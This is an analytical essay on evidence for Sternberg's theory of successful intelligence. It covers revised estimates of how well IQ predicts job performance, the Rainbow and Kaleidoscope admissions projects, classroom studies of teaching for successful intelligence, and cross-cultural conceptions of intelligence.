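For many years, the standard estimate of the correlation between IQ and job performance was 0.51, which Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998 in a summary of 85 years of research on hiring. More recent estimates are much lower, which makes it easier for a test of practical intelligence to predict performance as well as IQ does.

Schmidt and Hunter arrived at 0.51 by correcting the observed correlations upwards for unreliable supervisor ratings and for range restriction among the people hired.

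Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept that both corrections can be needed but argue that psychologists had corrected far too much for range restriction. If a company tests all its applicants and hires the top-scoring half, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60 percent of that among all applicants. If the correlation among these employees is 0.25 after allowing for unreliable ratings, the usual formula raises it to 0.40.

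But in about 80 percent of the studies, researchers tested current employees, whom the company had usually hired by some other method, such as an interview. Interview ratings and ability scores correlate only moderately. Even if they correlated at 0.50, choosing people by interview would normally leave the standard deviation of ability scores at 90 percent or more of its original size. Correcting for that reduction should raise the same correlation of 0.25 to 0.28 at most. Earlier reviewers had calculated the large correction from studies of applicants and applied it to all the studies.

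*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. The table below shows some of them.

| What the employer uses | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
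| Situational judgment test | – | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

General ability is no longer at or near the top. The best predictors are now mostly specific to a job, as we would expect if Sternberg is right that people need knowledge that IQ tests don't measure. Schmidt and Hunter would expect the same if job knowledge is the more immediate cause of performance. The low figure for years of experience fits Sternberg's view that what matters is how much people learn from experience.

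Situational judgment tests, the closest equivalent to tacit-knowledge tests, predict success slightly less well than tests of general ability do. Sternberg's claim that practical tests predict "as well as" IQ is therefore roughly right for these tests, but the claim that they predict better is not.

Sackett's estimate of 0.31 still relied on twentieth-century data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average observed correlation between general ability and job performance was 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. By that figure, general ability would predict job performance no better than situational judgment tests do, although the comparison mixes data from different periods.

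The practical difference between these estimates is smaller than it may seem. With a correlation of 0.51, about 67 percent of applicants who score above average on an ability test would also perform above average at work. The share is 60 percent with a correlation of 0.31 and 57 percent with 0.22. If the test predicted nothing, the share would be 50 percent.

A company can also use both kinds of test. If an ability test and a situational judgment test correlate with performance at 0.31 and 0.26, and with each other at 0.25, the ability test alone explains about 10 percent of the differences in performance, and the two together explain about 13 percent. This gain is useful and close to what Sternberg and his colleagues found in the army, but far from the 32 percent in the simulation.

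### Objections to the lower estimates

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that employers select for general ability even without testing it, because they consider education and interviews, which both partly reflect it. People also tend to end up in jobs that match their ability. Workers in any one occupation therefore differ less in ability than the general population does, and not correcting for this makes ability look less important than it is.

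Sackett and colleagues have a good answer when it comes to hiring. An employer wants to know how well a test would distinguish among the people who apply, and most of the sorting that Kulikowski describes happens before they do. But anyone who wants to know how much IQ matters for success in life has to count that sorting too, because a person who could not get through law school never appears in a study of lawyers. The lower estimates are probably better for choosing employees, but they understate how much ability affects which jobs people can do.

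Kulikowski also points out that Schmidt and Hunter's figure applied to jobs of medium complexity, while Sackett and colleagues did not separate jobs by complexity. General ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs, so the average across all jobs could be low even if the relationship is strong in some of them. The newer estimates cover job performance but not how well people learn in training, which general ability also predicts.

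These are reasons to be cautious about a single figure for all jobs. But 0.51 is still not a sound estimate of what an employer can expect, because it depends on a large correction to studies that mostly did not need it. Sackett and colleagues report that the new estimates relieved some practitioners because they had never been able to reproduce the old ones in their own companies.

### Education, occupation and income

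IQ predicts how far people get in education much better than it predicts how well they do their jobs. In 2007, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined long-term studies that measured intelligence first and success years later. Intelligence had a correlation of about 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. It did not predict success overwhelmingly better than school grades or parents' social and economic position did.

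IQ correlates highly with education partly because schools, like IQ tests, give people well-defined problems and grade the answers. Education then gives access to occupations, which would help explain why IQ also correlates fairly highly with occupational status. Income depends on many other things, including choices such as Ruth's move to legal aid.

Gottfredson (2018), in *g Theory*, compares higher general intelligence (g) to a tailwind that is weak in some parts of life and strong in others. In her view, it helps most when a task has a practical purpose, requires processing complex information, and must be done independently. This could explain some of Sternberg's results without a separate practical intelligence. Leading a company of soldiers is complex, but an officer doesn't do it alone, so g might give less of an advantage there than in solving technical problems. She also accepts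 that when IQ tests predict an outcome, this does not prove that whatever they measure caused it.

Researchers still disagree about using cognitive ability tests for selection. Woods and Patterson (2024), in *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing for selection*, argue that employers should immediately give the tests less weight when hiring for graduate and higher professional jobs. They would like employers to eventually replace the tests for these jobs. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, defend the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions.

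It is especially hard to predict how much ability will affect performance in graduate jobs. Universities have already selected the applicants partly for ability, but the work is often complex, so the remaining differences may matter more than they would in a simpler job. An employer could measure the effect by testing applicants, hiring without using the scores, and comparing the scores with performance a few years later.

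## Do broader tests improve university admissions?

Selective American colleges choose among applicants largely by school grades and by scores on the SAT or ACT. In 2001, Sternberg and his collaborators tried out a set of tests that could supplement the SAT. The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, funded the study, called the Rainbow Project.

### The Rainbow tests

The researchers tested 1,015 students (1,013 in later accounts) at eight four-year colleges, five community colleges and two high schools. The students answered multiple-choice questions from the STAT and did six new tasks, which Sternberg describes in his 2005 article.

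| Task | What students did | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Wrote captions for three of five *New Yorker* cartoons | Two judges rated cleverness, humor and originality |
| Written stories | Wrote two stories, at about 15 minutes each, with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers" | Four judges rated originality, complexity, emotional effect and description |
| Oral stories | Dictated two stories of up to five minutes, each based on a page of pictures | Six judges rated the same four qualities |
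| Movies | Watched seven short films about everyday problems | Students rated possible responses |
| Common sense | Read 15 problems from working life, such as dealing with tedious tasks | Students rated possible responses |
| College life | Read 15 problems from student life, such as a difficult roommate | Students rated possible responses |

The first three tasks measure creative ability far more directly than puzzles about "grue" objects do. The last three measure practical ability in the same way as the tacit-knowledge tests for managers. In one film, a student asks a professor for a letter of recommendation and gradually realizes that the professor does not know who he is.

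In *WICS*, Sternberg, Bonney and colleagues (2012) report that a factor analysis produced one factor for the creative tasks, one for the practical tasks, and one for all the multiple-choice questions, whichever ability they were supposed to measure. As with the STAT, the format of the tasks could explain all three factors, since the creative tasks all required students to make something up and the practical tasks all required them to rate responses.

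### How much better were the predictions?

Sternberg and colleagues had first-year grades for 793 of the college students. They report that adding the Rainbow tests to the SAT roughly doubled the share of the differences in first-year grades that could be explained. Adding the tests to both the SAT and high school grades raised the explained share by about half.

Sternberg usually emphasizes the doubling, but the increase of about half is more relevant to a college, which already has every applicant's school grades. In the Rainbow data, the SAT did not significantly improve predictions based on school grades, so doubling what the SAT explains alone is a fairly modest achievement.

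The table shows what such ratios could mean for picking students. The starting figures of 10 and 15 percent are invented.

| What the college uses | Share of differences in grades explained | Of 100 applicants with above-average predictions, how many earn above-average grades |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 10% | 60 |
| SAT and Rainbow | 20% | 65 |
| SAT and school grades | 15% | 63 |
| SAT, school grades and Rainbow | 22.5% | 66 |

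A college that picked at random would get 50 right. Suppose first-year grades have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a four-point scale, and a college admits the quarter of its applicants with the highest predicted grades. If it based those predictions on the SAT and school grades, its students would average about 0.30 points above what the whole applicant pool would have earned. Adding the Rainbow tests would raise this to about 0.36. That is a real gain for a large university, but the tests took each student two to four hours, and trained judges had to score the stories and captions.

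### Reasons to doubt the size of the gain

Because the tests took so long, the researchers randomly assigned each student only some of them. If every student took half the tests, for example, the correlation between any two tests would depend on only about 200 of the 793 students. Sternberg and colleagues say the design made the analysis so complex that they would not recommend it to others.

Chance alone can make extra tests appear to improve a prediction, especially in a small sample. Adding ten useless tests to a prediction that already explains 15 percent of the differences in grades would raise that share by about one percentage point in a sample of 793 students and about four points in a sample of 200.

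The researchers also pooled grades from colleges with very different standards, so an A from a community college counted the same as an A from a highly selective one. They say their results became stronger when they corrected for selectivity, but they reported the uncorrected figures because there is no agreed way to measure selectivity. The students' average SAT score was slightly above the national average and their scores varied widely, so range restriction was not a serious problem. But the study covered only a small selection of US colleges.

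Sternberg wrote in 2005 that a second phase would test a larger sample. But the College Board withdrew in 2006, as Viadero reported in *Ideas on Creative and Practical IQ Underlie New Tests of Giftedness* (2008). A spokeswoman said that admissions officers at some member colleges had objected to the tests and the board had chosen to work on validating its own writing test instead. No one has fully replicated the study, so the theory's best-known admissions figures still come from one sample.

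Students in the Rainbow Project also had no college place at stake. Niessen and Meijer (2020), in *Character-Based Admissions Criteria in the United States and in Europe*, warn that results from such studies often don't carry over to real admissions, where applicants have reason to present themselves favorably and to pay for coaching. They cite a test of interpersonal judgment that Belgian medical schools used to admit students. Its scores only weakly predicted later performance. In *On the Use of Broadened Admission Criteria in Higher Education* (2017), they argued that broader measures will often improve predictions only modestly even when nothing is at stake.

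Faking is mainly a problem for self-report questionnaires, and people can't fake the ability to write a funny caption. Coaching is a more serious worry. Sternberg and colleagues reply that there are no formal courses for the Rainbow tests, but there would be little reason to offer one until colleges started using the tests.

Linda Gottfredson, who had criticized the tacit-knowledge studies, told Viadero that practical and creative abilities are skills or achievements, not independent intelligences. Sternberg answers that all abilities are partly achieved, including those the SAT measures. The dispute hardly matters for a college, which already admits people for their achievements. It matters more for the theory, because a test of story writing could improve predictions without showing that there is a separate creative intelligence.

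### Differences between ethnic groups

Sternberg also wanted tests on which ethnic groups differed less than they do on the SAT. Latino students benefited most from the Rainbow tests. Black students' average scores were closer to those of white students on most of these tests, but a substantial gap remained on the practical tasks. The researchers had no data on family income or social class, so they could not separate the influence of these factors from that of ethnicity.

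A smaller gap on a new test does not reduce the gap in the combined score by the same amount. If a college gives two tests equal weight, and r is the correlation between them,

combined gap = (gap on one test + gap on the other) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

with all gaps in standard deviations. Suppose two groups differ by 1.0 on the SAT and not at all on a new test that is unrelated to it. The combined gap is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71. Niessen and Meijer work through a similar case and call the effect surprisingly small.

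Adding the second test would still matter to applicants. If the college set a cutoff that admitted the top 20 percent of the higher-scoring group, it would admit about 3 percent of the lower-scoring group using the SAT alone and 6 percent using both tests. The number admitted from that group would nearly double, but the groups' admission rates would still be far from equal.

Adding a test can also widen the gap. Two tests with gaps of 0.6 each and a correlation of 0.2 have a combined gap of 0.77. Sternberg told Scientific American that combining predictors usually increases ethnic differences. He was pleased that minority students did not lose ground when the researchers combined the new scores with the SAT and school grades.

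Niessen and Meijer also raise the possibility that some of the newer measures show smaller gaps only because they are less reliable. Random error hides real differences between groups just as it hides differences between individuals. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the gaps after correcting each test for unreliability.

### Kaleidoscope at Tufts

Sternberg became a dean at Tufts University in 2005 and soon had a chance to try his ideas on real applicants. According to the Tufts Journal's *Admissions pilot*, the university planned to start with students entering in September 2007. A separate test of several hours was impractical for a single university, so Tufts added optional questions to its application form and called the project Kaleidoscope.

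Applicants could answer one of about eight to ten questions at home, with no time limit. They might write a story called "Confessions of a Middle-School Bully", imagine what would have happened if Rosa Parks had given up her seat on the bus, or explain how they had persuaded friends of an unpopular idea. *Kaleidoscope* (Sternberg and Coffin, 2010) lists the questions for 2009, one of which was why Joan of Arc might have a desk job today. Applicants could also fill a sheet of paper with anything they liked, such as a cartoon, a costume design or a musical score.

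Admissions officers rated applicants' creative thinking, practical thinking and wisdom, and from the second year also their analytical thinking. They based the ratings on the essays and other evidence in the application, such as prizes. Usually only one officer rated each applicant. When two officers rated the same sample, their agreement was between 0.56 and 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This means that they put roughly four out of five pairs of applicants in the same order, not counting ties.

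The James G. Martin Center's *Rainbows and Kaleidoscopes, Oh My!*, a skeptical review of Sternberg's book on admissions, correctly objects that agreement between raters does not show that they can recognize wisdom in an 18-year-old's essay. Two officers could agree because they both like fluent writing. The review also argues that one college's gain is another's loss, since the applicants Tufts turns down go elsewhere. But this is true of the SAT and every other selection method, so the argument is about how much selective admissions matter.

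About half of the academically qualified applicants wrote an essay in the first year, and about two-thirds later. Writing one made no meaningful difference to their chances, but applicants who received the top rating in at least one category were about twice as likely to get in as the others. Good essays could not make up for a weak academic record. Sternberg told Pacific Standard, in *Testing College Applicants' Wisdom, Common Sense*, that the ratings helped most in choosing among the upper-middle group of applicants.

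Average SAT scores rose and fewer weak students applied, although some people at Tufts had feared that academic standards would fall. Tufts also admitted 30 percent more Black students and 15 percent more Hispanic students than the year before, according to Viadero. The 2012 article instead reports those percentages as increases in applications, and reports a rise of about 25 percent in Black students admitted.

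Kaleidoscope may not have caused any of this. Tufts was increasing its financial aid at the time, and its dean of admissions, Lee Coffin, said it was hard to tell the effects apart. The officers also knew applicants' race when rating them. Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that the project may have made the officers more aware of the benefits of diversity.

The grade results support the theory less than they first appear to. Among students with similar SAT scores and school grades, those with a Kaleidoscope rating earned significantly better first-year grades than those without one. But students with high ratings did not earn better grades than students with low ones. If creativity or wisdom had caused the difference, higher ratings should have gone with better grades. Motivation is a more likely explanation, since many of the rated students had chosen to do extra work on their applications.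 According to Wake Forest University's *Tufts and the Kaleidoscope Project*, Sternberg himself says that answering an optional question shows how much an applicant wants to attend.

Students with higher ratings did take part in more extracurricular, citizenship and leadership activities, and said they got more out of them. This is closer to what Sternberg hoped to find. However, officers could base their ratings on the whole application, including high school activities, so the ratings may partly have predicted leadership in college from leadership in high school, which colleges already consider.

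### A supplement to the GMAT

Sternberg and Jennifer Hedlund had earlier tested practical ability among business students at the University of Michigan. Business schools often require the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), which, like the SAT, mainly tests analytical skills. The researchers gave situational judgment problems and short-answer business cases to the students who entered in 1999 and 2000.

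The University of Michigan's *Testing practical intelligence is effective predictor of future success* reports that students with higher scores on these problems had better grades, held more leadership positions, and did better on a team consulting project. GMAT scores predicted grades but not necessarily performance on the project. The new scores improved on predictions from the GMAT and undergraduate grades, though Sternberg called the gain "modest". Women scored higher than men on the new problems and lower on the GMAT. Black students scored slightly lower than white students on the new problems but substantially lower on the GMAT.

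This is one of the more relevant results because the consulting project measures practical success better than an exam does. But range restriction biases the comparison toward the new test, because business schools select students partly by GMAT scores and Michigan had not selected anyone by the new test.

Lawrence Rudner, a vice president of the council that owns the GMAT, replied to Sternberg in *Re-Examining Intelligence* (2006), a letter to the magazine *BizEd*. He welcomed the research but said that Sternberg did not yet have evidence that a small pilot test could assess applicants accurately and repeatedly. The council had just summarized 273 studies of how well the GMAT predicts grades, covering more than 40,000 students. Rudner had an obvious interest in the matter, but two classes at one school are too little evidence for a national admissions test.

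### Are any of these tests still in use?

The Rainbow tests never became part of the SAT. The GMAT supplement seems to have remained a research project, although Michigan's head of business admissions was enthusiastic about its possible uses. Sternberg also started a similar program, Panorama, at Oklahoma State University. The admissions office considered it a success, but nobody had analyzed the results by the time Sternberg left.

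Kaleidoscope lasted longer, and Sternberg wrote in a 2015 review article that Tufts was still using it. Today, Tufts requires one essay about the applicant's interest in the university, and most applicants choose a second question from a list, according to CollegeVine's *How to Write the Tufts University Essays 2025-2026*. The choice of questions resembles Kaleidoscope, but it is unclear whether officers still rate the answers for creativity, practical ability and wisdom. According to Tufts Admissions' *Profile of the Class of 2030*, Tufts has also made the SAT and ACT optional, whereas Sternberg wanted to keep such tests and add to them.

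### Can first-year grades test a theory about life?

Sternberg's theory concerns whether people reach their own goals, but first-year grades mostly measure how well students do what their professors ask. A student who neglects her courses to start a theater company may get poor grades while achieving her own goals.

Grades are therefore a weak test of the theory whether or not the scores predict them. If creative and practical scores had not predicted grades, Sternberg could have replied that colleges mainly reward memory and analysis. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that the tests will predict better if professors start to reward other skills. When the scores do predict grades, the reason could be that people who write good stories also write good term papers. The scores would then help a college choose students, but they wouldn't show that the same skill helps people succeed in life.

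A more direct test would ask applicants about their goals, measure their abilities, and find out many years later how much progress they had made, allowing for goals that changed. Sternberg and his colleagues hoped to follow Tufts students through four years of college, but that would still have been too short. The first students admitted under Kaleidoscope are now in their late thirties. If Tufts kept the ratings, it could ask these graduates what they had wanted to do with their lives and how much of it they have done. Their memories of earlier goals would be imperfect, but their answers would bear on Sternberg's definition more directly than their first-year grades do.

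## Do students learn more when all three abilities are taught?

Sternberg argues that schools mostly reward memory and analysis, so students whose strengths are creative or practical learn less than they could. He wants teachers to cover the usual subject matter but have students use all three abilities to learn it. He calls this approach teaching for successful intelligence.

Sternberg illustrates the approach with a psychology course. For a memory task, students describe the main points of one theory of depression. For an analytical task, they compare two theories. For a creative task, they devise their own theory, and for a practical task, they work out how to use what they have learned to help a depressed friend.

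Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2004), in *Modern Theories of Intelligence Applied to Assessment of Abilities, Instructional Design*, predicted that students taught to use all three abilities would do better even on tests of plain recall. Someone who has compared, invented and applied theories of depression has stored the material in several forms and so has more ways to retrieve it. Thinking about the meaning of material also tends to help memory more than repeating it does. Most students will also get some tasks that suit them and others that make them work on a weakness, and the variety should keep students and teachers interested.

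Most of these reasons would hold even if analytical, creative and practical ability were all expressions of g. Better learning would therefore support the teaching method more strongly than the theory behind it.

### Training the skills directly

Some early experiments taught thinking skills instead of school subjects. In one, Sternberg had 81 people work out the meanings of unfamiliar words from context. Three groups received instruction, one of them in using the knowledge-acquisition components. All three then did better than a group that only practiced and a group that did nothing, and practice alone did not help. In another experiment, with 86 fourth-graders, children who learned to apply the same components to insight problems improved more than children who had ordinary lessons.

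These experiments show that people can learn the skills, at least well enough to do better on similar problems soon afterwards. They do not show whether students would learn more history or science.

### Matching students to teaching

Sternberg and his colleagues studied this question in a summer psychology course at Yale for high-school students. They used the STAT to select students who fit one of five patterns of ability: high analytical, high creative, high practical, high on all three, and low on all three. All the candidates were gifted, so "low" means low compared with the other candidates.

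All the students read the same textbook and attended the same lectures. In the afternoons, they went to discussion sections that emphasized memory, analytical, creative or practical work. The researchers graded each student's homework, two exams and independent project for memory, analytical, creative and practical quality.

All three ability scores predicted how well students did in the course, and the analytical score was always a significant predictor. Deborah Coates of the City University of New York repeated the study with low-income Black students and found that practical scores predicted performance better than analytical scores did.

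Students whose section matched their strengths also did better than students whose section did not, a result Sternberg considers more important. He concludes that children with creative and practical strengths may be at a disadvantage "in course after course, year after year". He does not give the size of the difference in his 2005 account.

A higher average for matched students does not by itself mean that schools should match them. The invented exam scores below show why.

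| | Analytical section | Creative section |
|---|---|---|
| Students strongest in analytical ability | 84 | 76 |
| Students strongest in creative ability | 72 | 70 |

The matched students average 77 (84 and 70), and the mismatched students average 74 (76 and 72). But both the analytical and the creative students did better in the analytical section, so a school with these results should put everybody there. Matching makes sense only if each kind of student does best in a different section.

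In a 2008 review of research on learning styles, Harold Pashler and three other psychologists said that evidence for matching must show this crossover pattern. They found hardly any studies that could have shown it. They considered the Yale course one of the closest but thought its evidence was weak.

Schools would also have trouble identifying each student's strongest ability. Even if two tests are each fairly reliable, the difference between a student's scores on them may not be:

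reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the tests − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose the analytical and creative tests each have a reliability of 0.75 and correlate at 0.60, about what Chooi and colleagues found for the STAT among university students. The reliability of the difference between the two scores is 0.15 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.38. Many students would switch from "creative" to "analytical" if they took the tests again. Selecting students with unusually uneven scores, as the Yale researchers did, reduces the problem but leaves most students without a clear match.

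### Teaching everybody in all three ways

In later studies, the researchers gave every student in a class analytical, creative and practical tasks, so teachers no longer had to sort students. Two of these studies compared the approach with critical-thinking lessons, which added only analytical tasks, and with traditional lessons that emphasized memory. The two studies involved 225 third-graders and 142 eighth-graders according to Sternberg's 2005 article, but 213 and 141 according to the full report.

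The third-graders attended two schools in Raleigh, North Carolina, and most came from poorer families. They spent 30 hours over ten weeks on a social studies unit about communities. In a traditional class, a police officer visited and the children wrote thank-you letters describing what they had learned. A critical-thinking class compared the powers of the president, the governor and the mayor. Children in the successful-intelligence classes did analytical work, but they also invented and advertised a government agency and planned how to deal with litter at their school.

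Afterwards, all the children took a test with 16 multiple-choice questions and six longer tasks, such as designing an ideal community. The successful-intelligence classes did best on the analytical and creative tasks. On the practical tasks, they did about as well as the critical-thinking classes, and both did better than the traditional classes.

Sternberg emphasizes that the successful-intelligence classes also did better on the multiple-choice questions, which mainly tested memory. This would be the most useful result for a teacher preparing children for ordinary exams, but the evidence from the third-graders is weak. After the researchers adjusted for ability-test scores, the overall difference among the three groups fell just short of statistical significance. The successful-intelligence classes had a significant advantage over the critical-thinking classes but only a borderline one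 over the traditional classes.

The eighth-graders' results provide stronger support. These were gifted students, mostly from middle- and upper-middle-class families, who took a three-week psychology course with seven hours of class a day. The successful-intelligence group clearly did best on 42 multiple-choice questions from the textbook publisher's collection. It also did best on the creative and practical exam questions, though not on the analytical ones. It did no better than the critical-thinking group on homework.

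### Three schools of thought, nine classrooms

The researchers analyzed these results as though each child had been assigned to a teaching method separately. In fact, they assigned whole classes. Children in the same class share a teacher, so a good teacher raises many scores at once. The usual adjustment is

effective number of students = actual number ÷ [1 + (class size − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the share of the differences in scores that lies between classes instead of within them. The Raleigh study had nine classes of about 24 children. If ρ were 0.15, a plausible value, the 213 children would provide about as much information as 48 children assigned individually.

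The adjustment cannot correct for differences between schools. All the traditional classes were at one Raleigh school, and all the other classes were at the second. The researchers reasonably separated them so that teachers would not copy one another's methods, but any other difference between the schools could have affected the comparison. In the eighth-grade study, each method had only two teachers, so a single excellent teacher could have produced much of the advantage.

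Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign students or teachers at random. They think teachers' extra enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the results because all the teachers received training. But the traditional teachers were trained in assessing portfolios of student work, and none of them collected portfolios during the study, so they had less reason to feel they were trying something new.

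The researchers also anticipate the objection that the traditional lessons sound "deadly". They reply that millions of students get such lessons, and say they would gladly accept excitement as the reason their method works. That is a fair answer for a school deciding how to teach, but it does not show that three distinct abilities are involved, since other lively lessons might work equally well.

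### The reading studies

The next three studies used the method to teach vocabulary and reading comprehension, mostly in poor urban districts in Connecticut. Sternberg's 2005 figure of 871 middle-school students combines 809 fifth-graders and 62 students in a summer program. The third study involved 432 high-school students.

The fifth-graders in New Haven kept their ordinary reading book. In the successful-intelligence classes, they made portraits of characters from details in the text, suggested why cows say "moo", and planned an escape from slavery in North Carolina to Canada. Teachers in the comparison classes learned and used memory techniques instead. This was a better comparison than the one in Raleigh because both sets of teachers had something new to try.

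In the summer program, high-achieving students from low-income families spent six weeks on two books, *A Raisin in the Sun* and *The Lottery Rose*. The high-school teachers added analytical, creative and practical tasks to existing lessons for four to six weeks. In a mathematics class, for example, students imagined Million, Billion and Trillion as characters in a television show.

The table shows average scores before and after each program, with the maximum score in brackets.

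| Study | Type of question | All three abilities taught | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade (24) | Analytical | 17.2 → 18.1 | 16.0 → 15.5 |
| | Creative | 12.2 → 12.9 | 12.3 → 10.5 |
| | Practical | 17.7 → 19.6 | 16.5 → 17.7 |
| Summer program (8) | Analytical | 4.6 → 5.2 | 4.4 → 4.3 |
| | Creative | 4.1 → 5.4 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| | Practical | 4.9 → 6.5 | 4.1 → 4.9 |
| High school (10) | Analytical | 5.1 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
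| | Creative | 4.2 → 5.6 | 4.7 → 5.4 |
| | Practical | 4.0 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 5.3 |

Students taught in all three ways improved more than the others on every type of question in every study. Sternberg wrote in 2005 that they "substantially outperformed" the others, but this overstates the results for the fifth-graders, who improved by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more than the comparison group, depending on the type of question. The difference was largest on the creative questions, mostly because the comparison group's scores fell. The tests before and after the program covered different stories, so the later creative questions may have been harder.

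Only the summer program assigned individual students at random, with 33 taking the course and 29 waiting until the following year. Because the students who waited had no reading course that summer, the result shows that six weeks of reading lessons are better than none, but not that analytical, creative and practical lessons are better than ordinary ones.

For the fifth-graders, the researchers randomly assigned four schools in the first year. In the second year, all four used the new method, and three newly recruited schools served as the comparison group. The high-school analysis covered only 199 of the 432 students, 99 from New Haven and 100 from a school in nearby Ansonia. The Ansonia students started well ahead on the practical questions, so the New Haven students had more room to improve.

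The high-school results suggest that excitement alone doesn't explain the gains. The high-school students improved even though 24 percent of them disliked the program and only 36 percent said they liked it, compared with about 81 percent of the fifth-graders.

### How close were the tests to the lessons?

The researchers wrote most of the tests themselves and included many questions of the kinds that only the successful-intelligence classes had practiced. One exam question in the psychology course required students to come up with their own theory of why people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence. Students who had already invented theories in class had an advantage. Their better answers show that they learned this skill, which matters if a school values it, but they may not have understood more psychology.

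The scorers did not know which students had received which lessons, so they could not deliberately favor one group. The questions themselves could still favor one group, though. Results on the multiple-choice questions from the psychology textbook are more convincing because the researchers did not write those questions. In the fifth-grade reading study, the researchers used scores from Connecticut's standard reading and writing tests to compare the groups at the start. Those scores could not show what students learned from the program because students had taken the tests about a year and a half before it began.

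### The large fourth-grade trial

Sternberg and his colleagues then tested the method on a much larger scale, with funding from the National Science Foundation. The trial, run in the early to mid-2000s, involved 7,702 fourth-graders in 223 classrooms at 113 schools in nine states. The classes studied language arts, mathematics and science. Some had lessons based on successful intelligence, while comparison classes used other teaching methods. The results appeared in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 2014.

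The advantage seen in earlier, smaller studies mostly disappeared. According to Wesleyan University's *Stemler's New Study Finds Educational Interventions Cannot Be "Scaled Up"*, students in the successful-intelligence classes did no better than the others in most comparisons. The comparison classes did better even less often. The method therefore did little harm, but it did not produce the general improvement the researchers had expected from the smaller studies.

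Steven Stemler, a Wesleyan psychologist who worked on the trial, said the main conclusion was that "context matters". A program can succeed in one place and fail in another because schools differ in poverty, leadership, parental involvement, and their teachers' experience and willingness. He thinks it may be a mistake to treat teaching like a factory process that can simply be expanded. He expects teacher training to work better when it prepares people for a particular kind of school.

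Context probably explains some of the difference. Researchers who work with a few schools can help teachers personally, which is much harder with 223 classrooms. But the earlier studies covered poor third-graders, gifted eighth-graders and high-school students in several subjects, and Sternberg and colleagues took that variety as a sign that the benefits were general. If the method works only in certain schools, researchers need to identify those schools in advance and show again that it works there.

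The earlier studies may also have overestimated the benefit. They had few classes, little random assignment, and tests that favored the new lessons. The same researchers developed and evaluated the method, so even if they were completely honest, they had many chances to make choices that helped it. They were also involved in the large trial, which makes its disappointing result more credible.

The published research as a whole is much more favorable. Across 24 studies from 1998 to 2019, training in successful intelligence raised achievement by an average of 0.63 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 74 percent of untrained students. If gains that large were typical of ordinary classrooms, they should have been easy to detect in the fourth-grade trial. Even a comparison using only a quarter of its 223 classes would normally detect a gain half that size. The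 average may be so high because small studies with good results are more likely to be published, or because many of the studies used tests that closely resembled the training.

### Newer studies

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Working Memory Training and Sternberg's Successful Intelligence*, Zakeri, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2025) tested the approach independently of Sternberg's group. They randomly assigned 51 girls at lower secondary schools in Tehran to successful-intelligence training, working-memory training or a control group. The successful-intelligence group had the highest scores for academic performance and social competence, and it still outscored the working-memory group two months later.

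Zakeri and colleagues improved on most of the earlier studies by assigning girls to groups at random and including a follow-up. However, each group had only 17 girls, so the true difference between two groups could easily be 0.7 standard deviations larger or smaller than the observed one. They also measured academic performance with a questionnaire instead of an exam, so girls who enjoyed the training may have described themselves as better students without having learned more.

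In 2025, Yu and colleagues proposed a framework for teaching academic English to international students, but they have not yet tested whether students learn more English with it. They suggest that students write research proposals and practice emailing professors, as well as write essays based on sources. They recommend treating Sternberg's three abilities as a guide to planning lessons, not as a settled account of how the mind is organized. A teacher could use the list to notice that a course never asks students to invent or apply anything.

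## How much does intelligence depend on culture?

Most of the people in the studies described so far had spent years in school and were used to taking tests. Sternberg's definition ties success to a person's society and culture, so he and his colleagues also studied children in East Africa and Alaska, whose daily lives required different skills.

The claim that intelligence depends on culture can mean that people in different cultures mean different things by "intelligence", that different environments reward different skills, or that the underlying mental processes differ. Sternberg accepts the first two claims and denies the third. He thinks a child in rural Kenya and a child in a New York suburb both have to notice problems, define them and choose strategies, although the problems have little in common.

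In *Context-Sensitive Cognitive and Educational Testing*, Sternberg (2017) sorts psychologists by whether they think intelligence has the same nature everywhere and whether they would use the same tests everywhere.

| | Same tests in every culture | Different tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has the same nature | Arthur Jensen | Robert Sternberg |
| Intelligence differs in nature | Richard Nisbett | John Berry |

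Jensen holds that a good translation of a test is enough to measure intelligence in another culture. Nisbett gives people in different countries the same problems and finds that they think about them differently. Berry, a cross-cultural psychologist, holds that intelligence can be understood and measured only within a particular culture. Sternberg holds that researchers must build a new test from the daily life of each culture, then interpret the scores with a single theory.

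### What do people mean by "intelligent"?

In 1981, Sternberg and three colleagues asked Americans in a supermarket, a train station and a college library to list the behavior of intelligent people. Other people then rated the items, and the ratings fell into three groups: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. In a 1997 study by Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg, people in Taiwan also described a general thinking ability, but they added understanding other people, understanding oneself, and knowing when to show one's intelligence and when to hide it.

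In *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001) identified four main concepts of intelligence among the Luo people of western Kenya: *rieko* (knowledge and skill), *luoro* (respect), *paro* (initiative) and *winjo* (understanding how to handle real-life problems). Classmates, teachers and other adults rated children on each. Only the ratings of *rieko* correlated with the children's scores on Western ability tests and their achievement in English and mathematics.

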